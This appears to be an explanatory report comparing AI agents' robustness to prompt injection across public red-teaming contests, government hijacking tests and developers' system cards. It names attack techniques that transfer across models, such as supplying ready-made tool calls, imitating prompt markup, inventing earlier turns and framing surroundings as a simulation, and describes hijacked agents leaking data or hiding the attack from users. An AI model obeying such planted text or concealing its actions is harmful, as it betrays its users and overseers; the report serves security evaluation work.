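The system card also corrects an error in earlier ones. Gray Swan found that its Claude 5 runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. Anthropic had changed its API so that the newest models think by default, and the test software hadn't turned thinking off. The error affected the coding and computer-use tests, and the table above uses the corrected settings.

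This undermines the comparisons of thinking on and off in those two tests in earlier system cards for Claude 5 models. The models were thinking in both conditions, so the difference between the results, whether large or small, doesn't measure the effect of thinking. The figures labelled "without thinking" are also unsuitable for comparing a Claude 5 model with an older model that ran without thinking.

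The correction applies only to Claude 5 models, so it doesn't affect the comparisons for Claude 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports these ASRs without additional safeguards. The coding and computer use rates are for a single attempt, and the browser rates are per attempt. Each cell shows the rate without extended thinking, then with it.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
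|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 31.6%, 18.3% | 19.0%, 41.8% | 16.2%, 20.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.7%, 0.3% | 35.4%, 28.0% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0%, 0.0% | 20.0%, 17.8% | 0.5%, 0.3% |

Thinking lowered the attack success rate in five of the nine comparisons and raised it in three. For Sonnet 4.5, it lowered the rate in coding but more than doubled it in computer use. Yet given 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in 92.9% of the computer-use scenarios whether thinking was on or off, so thinking affected how often attacks worked more than whether one eventually would.

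On a separate set of attacks that Gray Swan had collected from human testers, an attacker with 100 attempts had a 14.8% chance of succeeding against Opus 4.6 without extended thinking and a 21.7% chance with it. Anthropic found this surprising because thinking had made previous Claude models more robust and had not made Opus 4.6 more vulnerable in its other tests. It couldn't investigate because it had no access to the scenarios or the model's outputs. But its own results for Sonnet 4.5 show that thinking had not always helped previous models.

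### Steering without an instruction

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents buy the best product for their user in online shops designed to favour other products. The shops use common sales tactics, such as sponsored placement, fees that appear late in the purchase and claims that stock is running out. Each task has exactly one product that best meets the user's request. The researchers also ran a neutral version of each shop with the same products and prices.

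In the neutral version of a general retail shop, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product every time at low effort. In the manipulative version, it did so in 51.7% of episodes at low effort and 90.0% at high effort. GPT-5.5 managed it in only 11.7% of manipulative episodes at low effort, but in about half at the medium (50.0%) and high (48.3%) settings.

This tests whether the environment can steer an agent, which is not quite prompt injection. A sponsored listing need not contain any instruction, so the agent can fail while obeying only its user. Li, Epperson and colleagues also distinguish such shops from attacks, since a shop may be working as its owner intended. Extra reasoning probably helped partly because the agent compared more products or checked the full price, and neither skill would help it decide whether to obey an instruction in an email.

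The improvement also depended on the size of the shop. With 2,112 products over 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort bought the best product in 90.0% of neutral episodes but in none of the 50 manipulative ones. In every failure it stopped on the first page, so more reasoning did not help because the agent never reached the information it needed.

### Reasoning models as a class

Comparisons between reasoning models and other models are less informative than these same-model pairs, because the models also differ in their training. In the public contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, thinking was switched off for all but three of the 13 models (Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5), to be fair to models that couldn't think. The highest ASR per attempt was 8.5%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking on, and the lowest was 0.5%, for Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking off. When the researchers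 tried attacks from other models on Kimi K2, 35% succeeded without thinking and 30% with it, an improvement much smaller than the differences between developers.

Reasoning models are therefore not reliably more robust to prompt injection. OpenAI's o1 was more likely than any other model in WASP to start pursuing the attacker's goal, although two related models had encouraging results on simple web pages. The evidence also doesn't support the obedience hypothesis's prediction that more thinking generally makes models easier to hijack.

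*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which studies adversarial attacks in general, proposes that extra computation helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. Some of the mixed results on injection fit this explanation. Sonnet 5, the more robust of the two Claude 5 models against the stronger coding attacker, gained from thinking, while Opus 5 did not. But Qwen3-14B also gained, even though attacks on it succeeded 94% of the time without thinking, and Nemotron, which had seemed the most robust model in the same experiment, became far easier to hijack with thinking.

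## Public attack competitions and government tests across developers

Public attack contests are well suited to comparing developers because many people attack many models in the same scenarios. Gray Swan has run two large ones with help from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One was the Agent Red Teaming competition, held in 2025. The other was the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Dziemian and colleagues analysed and whose results came out in March 2026.

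Contestants adapt their attacks, so a developer can't do well just by training a model on published ones. Gray Swan also hid the models' names. In the Arena, each participant saw a different set of invented names, listed alphabetically, and the first model on the list was the default target. This made the default effectively random and made it hard to single out a model for its reputation.

The drawback is that participants choose their own targets, and 50 of the Arena's 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Suppose two equally robust models each receive 10,000 attempts. A skilled attacker succeeds 5% of the time on either model, and everyone else succeeds 0.5% of the time. If the skilled attacker makes 2,000 of the attempts on the first model but 200 on the second, the first will have an ASR of 1.4% and the second about 0.6%.

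Dziemian and colleagues looked for signs that uneven attention from attackers had affected the results. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to attack success rate (ASR). Uneven attention is therefore a less likely explanation for large differences in ASR, but these counts don't show which models the best attackers spent their time on.

### The Agent Red Teaming competition

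*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes the first contest, which ran for a month and paid $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan (2025) released the contest's 44 scenarios in four waves. Each scenario gave an agent simulated tools and a policy to follow, and participants tried to make the agent break the policy. An automated judge scored the attempts, and participants could appeal to human experts. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models from eight developers. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly in every scenario.

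Many of these attacks were direct, with the participant acting as the agent's user. In one scenario, the user tried to persuade an agent working as a medical clerk to open another patient's records. An indirect attack might plant log entries to make an agent change a system's file permissions.

| Type of violation | ASR, direct attacks | ASR, indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
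| Adopting a conflicting objective | 7.0% | none tested |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These rates are much higher than the 3.4% of attempts that succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million). This is probably because Zou and colleagues calculate the rates per user session, and a participant could make several attempts in one session.

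Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones, but the two kinds of attack had different goals. The medical clerk's user requested something the developer's rules expressly forbade. An attacker who plants an instruction can request an action that the agent is normally allowed to take, and that is harmful only because the user doesn't want it. The higher success rate of indirect attacks therefore may not count against the source-tracking hypothesis, even though a tool result should carry less authority than a user's request.

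Zou and colleagues tested whether capability protects a model by comparing GPQA Diamond scores with the success rates of attacks developed on other models. More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable, but there were large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not proportionally more robust. The researchers concluded that size and capability had at most a limited relation to robustness, and they reached a similar conclusion about extra reasoning.

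OpenAI's o3 entered the contest late, after participants had weeks to learn which attacks worked, and this may have raised its ASR.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The second contest dropped direct attacks. Participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or a shop's database, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a graphical interface through screenshots and mouse clicks. The rates for individual models exclude four scenarios from a trial round. Three models that couldn't process images were tested on only 29 scenarios, and GPT-5.1 was added halfway through.

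Each scenario began mid-conversation. The participant filled in one piece of outside text, such as a product review or a comment in a file, and the agent then took its turn, which could include several tool calls. The harmful action resembled what the agent was already doing. In one scenario, the user asked for a five-star review of a product, and the participant tried to make the agent post a one-star review and report that it had done as asked.

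Most attacks had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. These always included whether the reply concealed the attack, and could include whether it gave the user a false explanation. The attack succeeded only if the action occurred and every score was above 7. Seven scenarios tested only the action, and two tested only the reply.

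Because of this double requirement, the ASR understates how often agents did what the attacker wanted. The last column below estimates how often they did so by dividing the ASR by the share of harmful actions that also passed the reply test. The estimates are rough because nine scenarios did not use both tests.

| Model | ASR per attempt | Harmful actions that also passed the test of the reply | Estimated share of attempts with the harmful action |
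|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | 2.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack success rate was 17 times that of Opus 4.5, but Gemini took the harmful action only about eight times as often. The gap was smaller still by scenario, as participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios and Opus in 13.

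The ranking also depends on the mix of scenarios. Overall, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool-using agents, 3.1% on agents operating a graphical interface and 2.5% on coding agents. Gemini was especially vulnerable in the graphical scenarios, with an ASR of 16.2% compared with 8.9% in tool use. It would still have ranked last without them, but by a much smaller margin. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from real transcripts, which may resemble what the models saw in safety training.

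Anthropic proposed the contest, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper, as did people from OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic's models also performed best. The hidden names and the automatic check of the agent's actions make favouritism unlikely, but Anthropic may have known better than some competitors what kind of attack to prepare for.

Participants had advantages that most real attackers lack. They could read the conversation so far, and they knew exactly which tool call to trigger. Gray Swan also asked companies to turn off the filters that some of them run around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Successes against every model still grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants did not run out of attacks that worked.

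In an informal 2026 challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret (Willison, 2026). About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. If attacks had succeeded at the 0.5% rate recorded against Opus 4.5 in the Arena, about 30 would have worked. But the assistant's prompt explicitly prohibited revealing credentials or running commands because of an email, and the challenge had only one scenario. In the Arena, 24 of the 37 scenarios also had no successful attacks against Opus 4.5, although each received only about 320 attempts on average.

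### What 13 models can show about capability

Across the Arena's 13 models, ASR and GPQA Diamond scores had a correlation of −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly less vulnerable. The p-value was 0.3, meaning that if capability and ASR were unrelated, about 30% of samples this size would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative.

Thirteen models are too few to settle the matter. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which includes a strong protective effect, no effect and a mild harmful one. A study would need about 80 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.31. With 13 models, the true correlation would have to be about 0.7 in either direction to give the same chance. The 13 models also aren't independent, since three come from Anthropic and two each from OpenAI and Amazon.

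The capability scores come from outside sources, mainly the research group Epoch AI, and may have been measured under different settings from those in the contest, where thinking was off for ten of the models. Neither contest measured how well the models follow instructions, so the correlation helps show whether robustness grows with general ability but provides little direct evidence on whether stronger instruction-following makes models more vulnerable.

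The Arena result makes the early benchmark results look less general. Yi and colleagues' correlation of 0.64, measured on chat models from 2023, had an interval of about 0.33 to 0.83, which doesn't overlap with the Arena's. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, though both intervals assume the models are independent. The Arena used newer models, but it also had agents with tools, attackers who adapted, and clearly harmful goals, so the comparison can't show which of these changes mattered.

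Within the Claude 4.5 family, robustness rose with capability, as ASR fell from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Comparing models within a family is better than comparing them across developers, but the estimates in the table above weaken this evidence. From Haiku to Opus, ASR fell by more than 60%, while the estimated rate of harmful actions fell by only about a third. Much of Opus's advantage came from replies that failed the attacker's conditions, for instance by mentioning what it had done. Such replies help the user, but because they follow the action, they don't show that the model recognised whose instruction it was following. Haiku also ran with thinking on and the other two without it, and Opus was the newest of the three. Amazon's two models fit the same pattern, since Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier.

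Models with similar capability could have different attack success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Because of cases like this, Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training affect its robustness more than its capability does. They interpreted the first contest the same way.

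This inference is plausible, but it relies partly on ruling out other explanations. Six of the nine developers entered only one model, so the developer's influence can't be separated from the model's. The Claude models are similar to one another in both capability and ASR, as are the two GPT-5 models, so comparisons within those families can't establish whether the developer or the model's capability matters more. The contest also didn't vary anyone's training. Experiments such as Meta-SecAlign, which changed the training of a single model, are better evidence that training can make this much difference.

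Meta's SecAlign-70B also did poorly in the Arena for a model trained specifically to ignore planted instructions. Gray Swan collected up to nine successful attacks per model in each scenario, and found 217 against SecAlign and 44 against Opus 4.5. Given the limit of nine, participants must have broken SecAlign in at least 25 scenarios. Its training had stopped nearly all the attacks in a fixed set, but people who could revise their attacks still found many that worked. The Claude and GPT-5 models were therefore more robust because of either something beyond this kind of training or a much more extensive version of it.

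More rounds of the contest would help by testing more models. Dziemian and colleagues planned quarterly updates and wanted the next round to test every model with thinking both on and off. In August 2026, the most recent contest results in Gray Swan's *Latest News* were still those from March.

### Why attacks transfer mostly from robust models to weak ones

After the Arena, Gray Swan reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Because every model faced nearly the same attacks, participants' choices of target affected the results less than in the Arena. Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding, while 53% succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% against Nova 1 Premier. Against the new Gemini 3 Pro, 16% succeeded, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. That comparison favours the newer model, since 344 of the attacks were included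 because they had already succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Whether an attack carried over to other models depended heavily on which model it had first beaten:

- The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, in 44% to 81% of tries.
- Attacks that had beaten Sonnet 4.5 worked in 12% to 69% of tries elsewhere, and were the only ones from another model to succeed more than 10% of the time on Opus.
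- Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked in only 1% to 5% of tries on Opus, but in more than 10% on every other model.
- Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked in 25% to 64% of tries on the more vulnerable models, 1% on Sonnet and none on Opus.

The first contest had shown a similar pattern. Attacks also transferred especially well between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks worked across different models.

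Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome good safety training exploits a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, which other models share. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also mentions a shared weakness in instruction following, but only as a potential explanation for attacks that work widely.

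A simpler possible explanation for the one-way pattern is that some attacks are stronger than others. Suppose 5% of attacks are strong and the rest are weak. Strong attacks succeed 80% of the time on a vulnerable model and 10% of the time on a robust one. Weak attacks succeed 40% of the time on the vulnerable model and never on the robust one. Every attack that beats the robust model is then strong, so it has an 80% chance of working on the vulnerable model. But fewer than one in ten of the attacks that beat the vulnerable model are strong, so only about 1% of them will work on the robust model. These invented figures give transfer rates close to the results for Opus and Qwen.

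Scenario difficulty could add to the effect. Gray Swan reran each attack in its original scenario, so the attacks that had beaten Opus were all tested in scenarios where Opus could be beaten, and those scenarios may have been easy to attack on any model. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which would make their attacks carry over more often than attacks written for one model alone.

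The results show that models from different developers fail in some of the same ways. Attacks on Opus often worked on other models too. The largest group of nearly identical attacks in the Arena contained 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. They presented the agent's surroundings as a simulation with its own controls, so that the planted text looked like privileged instructions. In the first contest, participants could reuse one attack by changing only the harmful request. It worked in 58% of the scenarios tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

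These examples suggest that part of the shared weakness is in tracking where instructions come from, because the attacks disguise the source. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks by technique, and the three that did best in the rerun each succeeded about 30% of the time: supplying a ready-made tool call, imitating the markup that separates parts of a prompt, and inventing earlier turns of the conversation. The differences were small in the contest itself, where imitated markup succeeded in 4.0% of the attempts that used it and directly telling the agent to override its rules succeeded in 3.4%. Most attempts combined several techniques, so these rates can't isolate the effect of one.

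The shared weakness could come from instruction-following training, similar pretraining text, or similar ways of formatting conversations. All 13 models in the Arena had been trained to follow instructions, so there were no untuned models to compare them with. Even if this training did create the weakness, models that had more of it, or that follow instructions better, wouldn't necessarily be easier to hijack. Attacks succeeded far less often on some of the 13 models than on others.

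### CAISI's hijacking tests

Government testers have also compared models using attacks they developed themselves. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, shows how much new attacks can change a result. CAISI used AgentDojo to test an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. In the simulated office, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the user tasks, and the best of these attacks succeeded 81% of the time on the remaining tasks. The new attacks also worked in the bank, travel and Slack settings, although they had not been designed for them. The 11% rate therefore reflected the age of the attacks as well as the model's robustness.

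CAISI also repeated attacks with five goals 25 times each, and the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The goals varied widely in difficulty, which kept the rise from being larger. Sending a stranger a harmless email, for example, is much simpler than copying a user's largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom note.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on the US frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests,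 compared with 4% for the US models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

The best US model was also more capable than the best DeepSeek model on almost every test, so the comparison between countries fits the idea that robustness grows with capability. The DeepSeek models fit it less well, because NIST calls V3.1 the best of the three at ordinary tasks but R1-0528 the most secure. The announcement was openly promotional, with the US commerce secretary declaring that American AI "dominates". The Arena gives its security findings some independent support, since participants there broke DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it faced.

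By 2026, an open model from China had done much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used a private test in which agents handle simulated emails, calendars and documents, and counted an agent as hijacked even if it completed only part of the attacker's task. For each combination of model, attacker's goal and place to plant the attack text, CAISI chose the best of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program to develop attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for more rounds than the other open models but fewer than the closed US models, although this part covered only one goal and one place to plant the text.

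CAISI tested the US models with the filters and other safeguards that their developers provide to the public, but ran the open models on its own servers without adding any. Some of the US models' advantage in this comparison may therefore come from software outside the model.

Comparing GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 Pro avoids this problem, because both are open models that CAISI ran without extra safeguards. They were about equally capable. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond and 75.3% on a test of fixing real software faults, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90.4% and 73.6%. Yet CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably more robust to hijacking than the other open models. The difference may well come from training, but Z.ai did not report any agent-security results.

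## Developers' tests of successive model generations

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, reporting its pre-release test results. Anthropic's cards are especially useful for tracking vulnerability to prompt injection across generations. When VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures in early 2026, only one company had published how attack success rates (ASRs) rise with repeated attempts and how much its safeguards reduce them.

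Anthropic's models differ in size as well as age. Sonnet models are smaller than Opus models, and the Mythos and Fable models are the most capable. Mythos and Fable models with the same number are the same model, but Fable has more safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the newest pair to November 9, 2026. The results below cover models from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1.

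### Four settings and changing tests

The system cards cover coding, tool use, computer use (operating a desktop through its graphical interface) and browsing. The table gives results for three of these, all without added safeguards. Where results were available with thinking both on and off, the table uses those with thinking on. Anthropic has replaced some tests over time, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The Mythos Preview results come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's figures, and the Opus 4.8 results come from VentureBeat.

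| Setting | System card | What the rate counts | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | Single attempts | Opus 4.5 0.3%, Opus 4.6 0.0% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Single attempts | Opus 4.5 28.0%, Opus 4.6 17.8%, Sonnet 4.6 12.0%, Mythos Preview 0.43% |
| Browser | Opus 4.6 | All attempts | Opus 4.5 6.4%, Opus 4.6 0.3% |
| Browser | Mythos Preview | Environments broken | Opus 4.6 80.4%, Sonnet 4.6 55.4%, Mythos Preview 0.7% |
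| Browser | Opus 4.8 | All attempts | Sonnet 4.6 50.7%, Mythos Preview 5.9%, Opus 4.8 31.5% |
| Browser | Fable 5.1 | All attempts | Fable 5 6.0%, Opus 5 2.1%, Sonnet 5 0.3%, Fable 5.1 2.6% |

Computer use shows the clearest improvement. The success rate for a single attempt fell from 28.0% to 0.43% in three generations. The test probably didn't change between the two system cards, since Opus 4.6 has the same scores in both. Attackers who tried repeatedly did much better against the older models. With 200 attempts, they broke 78.6% of the computer-use scenarios on Opus 4.6, and 57.1% with safeguards on, according to SuperAlign. In coding, 200 attempts produced no successes.

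The browser results depend heavily on the attacks used. In the Opus 4.6 system card, attacks on the model succeeded in 0.3% of attempts. Two months later, attackers broke it in 80.4% of 148 browser environments. The difference in units can hardly explain the change, because at 0.3% per attempt, even 200 independent attempts at every environment would break only about 45% of them. The newer test must have been much harder. Mythos Preview's results also worsened. In April, attacks broke it in one of 148 environments, but in the test Anthropic used for Opus 4.8, they succeeded in 5.9% of attempts.

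Opus 4.6 was also easier to hijack than the smaller, less capable Sonnet 4.6, both in the browser and in computer use. Mythos Preview, which was more capable than either, was far harder to hijack in the same tests. Vulnerability doesn't rise or fall steadily with capability across these three models, although the comparison between Opus and Sonnet would, on its own, fit the obedience hypothesis.

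Newer models are not consistently less vulnerable to prompt injection. Opus 4.8 is newer than Mythos Preview, but browser attacks succeeded against it about five times as often. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which is newer than both, scored between them on coding and computer-use safety tests. On an outside benchmark of prompt injection, however, Mythos 5 had the best result of any model up to then.

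### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan built that benchmark from successful attacks in its public contests. The September 2026 version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. It covers coding, tool use and computer use, and the attacks aim at serious harms such as stealing private data or making payments. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. All the models had thinking on.

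| Model | September, 1 attempt | September, 10 attempts | September, 15 attempts | July, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | not yet released |

Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time. The rate for most of the others was between 24% and 53%.

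Scores from different versions of the benchmark don't belong in one series. The September version had nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and the scores of both models tested in July more than doubled in under six weeks. Opus 5 went from 2.0% in the July column, which comes from The Decoder, to 4.8% in September, and Fable 5 went from 2.8% to 6.5%. Because the benchmark changed, these increases don't show that the models became more vulnerable. Comparisons within a version use a fixed set of attacks, and they show real improvements. The ASR fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 in the July version, and from 4.8% for Opus 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1 in the September version.

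Gray Swan's attacks on Fable 5.1 worked in only five of 7,124 runs. Most of these were in computer use, where the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use. A handful more successes would have doubled Fable 5.1's score, although it would still have been well below Opus 5's.

Comparisons between developers have further problems. Gray Swan turned off Anthropic's detectors for injected text but left on the filters that block dangerous requests about hacking or biology. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which Anthropic notes may have their own safeguards. Choosing attacks that work on many models also favours a model with unusual weaknesses, because an attack that works only on that model is unlikely to be included.

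Anthropic excludes models that took part in the contests from its comparison. People wrote attacks specifically to beat those models, so the models do worse than ones that didn't take part. Excluding them makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes some older models from the series.

### Successive GPT and Gemini models

OpenAI's published tests have changed even more than Anthropic's. According to VentureBeat, the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. OpenAI later dropped that test because recent models nearly always passed it.

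For GPT-5.6, the company switched to testing with attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that generation, failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an attack success rate on Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks but 3.77% for indirect ones. Sol did slightly worse against indirect attacks than the other two models of its generation, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%).

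OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test of indirect injection | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacks, ASR per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, ASR within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The ASR fell by a factor of 18 on OpenAI's test but only by a factor of about three on Gray Swan's. The tests' different units explain little of this gap. If the attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a fall by a factor of three and a half. The gap is more likely to exist because OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red and then tested it with attacks of the same kind. Gray Swan's attacks came from elsewhere, so they are a better guide to how far the training generalises.

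Astra's 8.5% is slightly better than the 9.2% that Anthropic reported for Gemini 3.7 Flash. However, OpenAI used 1,810 attacks, six more than Anthropic, and tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. The two figures are nearly comparable, but a difference of less than one percentage point is too small to rank the models.

OpenAI also tested both models on a browsing task with no internet connection, only a simulated message board. Posts on the board encouraged the agent to reveal private information or approve access that nobody had authorised. OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to make it tempting. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. Both models found the board in at least 97.5% of runs, and Astra interacted with it in 27%, so Astra's result can't be explained by it never encountering the posts. OpenAI presents this as a test of communication between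 agents, but it closely resembles indirect prompt injection.

The improvement was uneven across the GPT-6 generation. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI released in October, which imply an ASR of 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol. That is closer to GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77% than to Astra's 0.21%. If OpenAI used the same attacks for all three models, moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol reduced the ASR much less than Astra's result suggests.

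The published tests of Gemini are more varied. One used an automated attacker that generates injections, discards those that fail and builds on the promising ones. SecurityWeek reports that, in an email scenario, the attacker's success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on such attacks. Gemini 3 Pro did better again in Gray Swan's rerun of contest attacks, although that set of attacks favoured the newer model.

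There is less evidence on Gemini 4. PromptArmor describes *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks, as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, other tests have found the model very hard to hijack, but *FrontierBreach* shows that it is still possible. As a security company, PromptArmor has a commercial reason to stress both that its benchmark is difficult and that leading models remain vulnerable.

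### Why a fixed set of attacks can flatter a model

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. Some attacks used the model's internals to search for effective text, some used reinforcement learning or other automated searches, and some came from people. The original evaluations reported an attack success rate close to zero for most of the defences. With the adapted attacks, the rate rose above 90% for most of them.

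The title refers to the order in which developers and attackers act. A developer must commit to a defence before releasing it, and the attacker can then study it for as long as needed. Replaying old attacks reverses this order, because the developer can prepare for attacks that already exist.

The result shows that a defence can have a low attack success rate against old attacks and a very high one against new attacks. Anthropic cites the paper for this reason and also tests its models with Gray Swan's Shade. The 12 defences were mostly research prototypes, so adaptive attacks won't necessarily succeed 90% of the time on every commercial model.

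Shade's agents search for attacks, learn by reinforcement which ones work, and draw on ideas from human attackers. In the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on the test's 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it without further training against the newer ones. This gives Shade an advantage over most real attackers, who can't practise on the exact task their victim will run. But an attacker trained against the newest models might do better still.

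The next table gives attack success rates per attempt, with thinking on and Anthropic's detectors off. Shade carried out the attacks in the coding and computer-use tests. For the browser test, Anthropic used attacks that had worked against Opus 4.7 and made ten attempts in each of 110 environments.

| Model | Coding, earlier Shade | Coding, stronger Shade | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
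| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 2.25% | 0.28% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.18% | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.50% | 6.04% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 0.07% | 2.64% |

The first two columns cover the same 40 coding scenarios. With the stronger version of Shade, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5 had one of the lowest attack success rates. A developer could accurately quote any of these figures, but only the highest shows how often a well-prepared attacker can succeed.

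Sonnet 5, a less capable model, resisted the stronger attacker much better than Opus 5 did, with thinking on or off. It was also the most robust in the browser. In computer use, however, Opus 5 did better.

Every model looks less secure when results are counted by scenario. The stronger version of Shade succeeded against each model in at least 36 of the 40 coding scenarios within 200 attempts. In computer use, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only two of 14 scenarios, once in each. Anthropic regards the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in computer use as noise.

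### When an older model answers

Fable 5.1's ASR of 56.87% against the stronger Shade includes responses from an older model, Opus 4.8. Planted instructions in coding tests often look like hacking, and Anthropic's filters sent about 64% of the requests in this test to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were against Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

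The overall rate is a weighted average of the two models' rates. If f is the share of requests that go to the older model, then

overall ASR = f × (older model's ASR) + (1 − f) × (newer model's ASR).

With the filter diverting roughly 65% of requests to the older model and Fable 5.1's attack success rate at zero, the older model's rate must have been about 88% to produce the observed overall rate of 57%. If the filter had diverted every request, the overall rate would have been about 88%, with no change in Fable 5.1. A more sensitive filter can therefore make a new model look worse at resisting injection.

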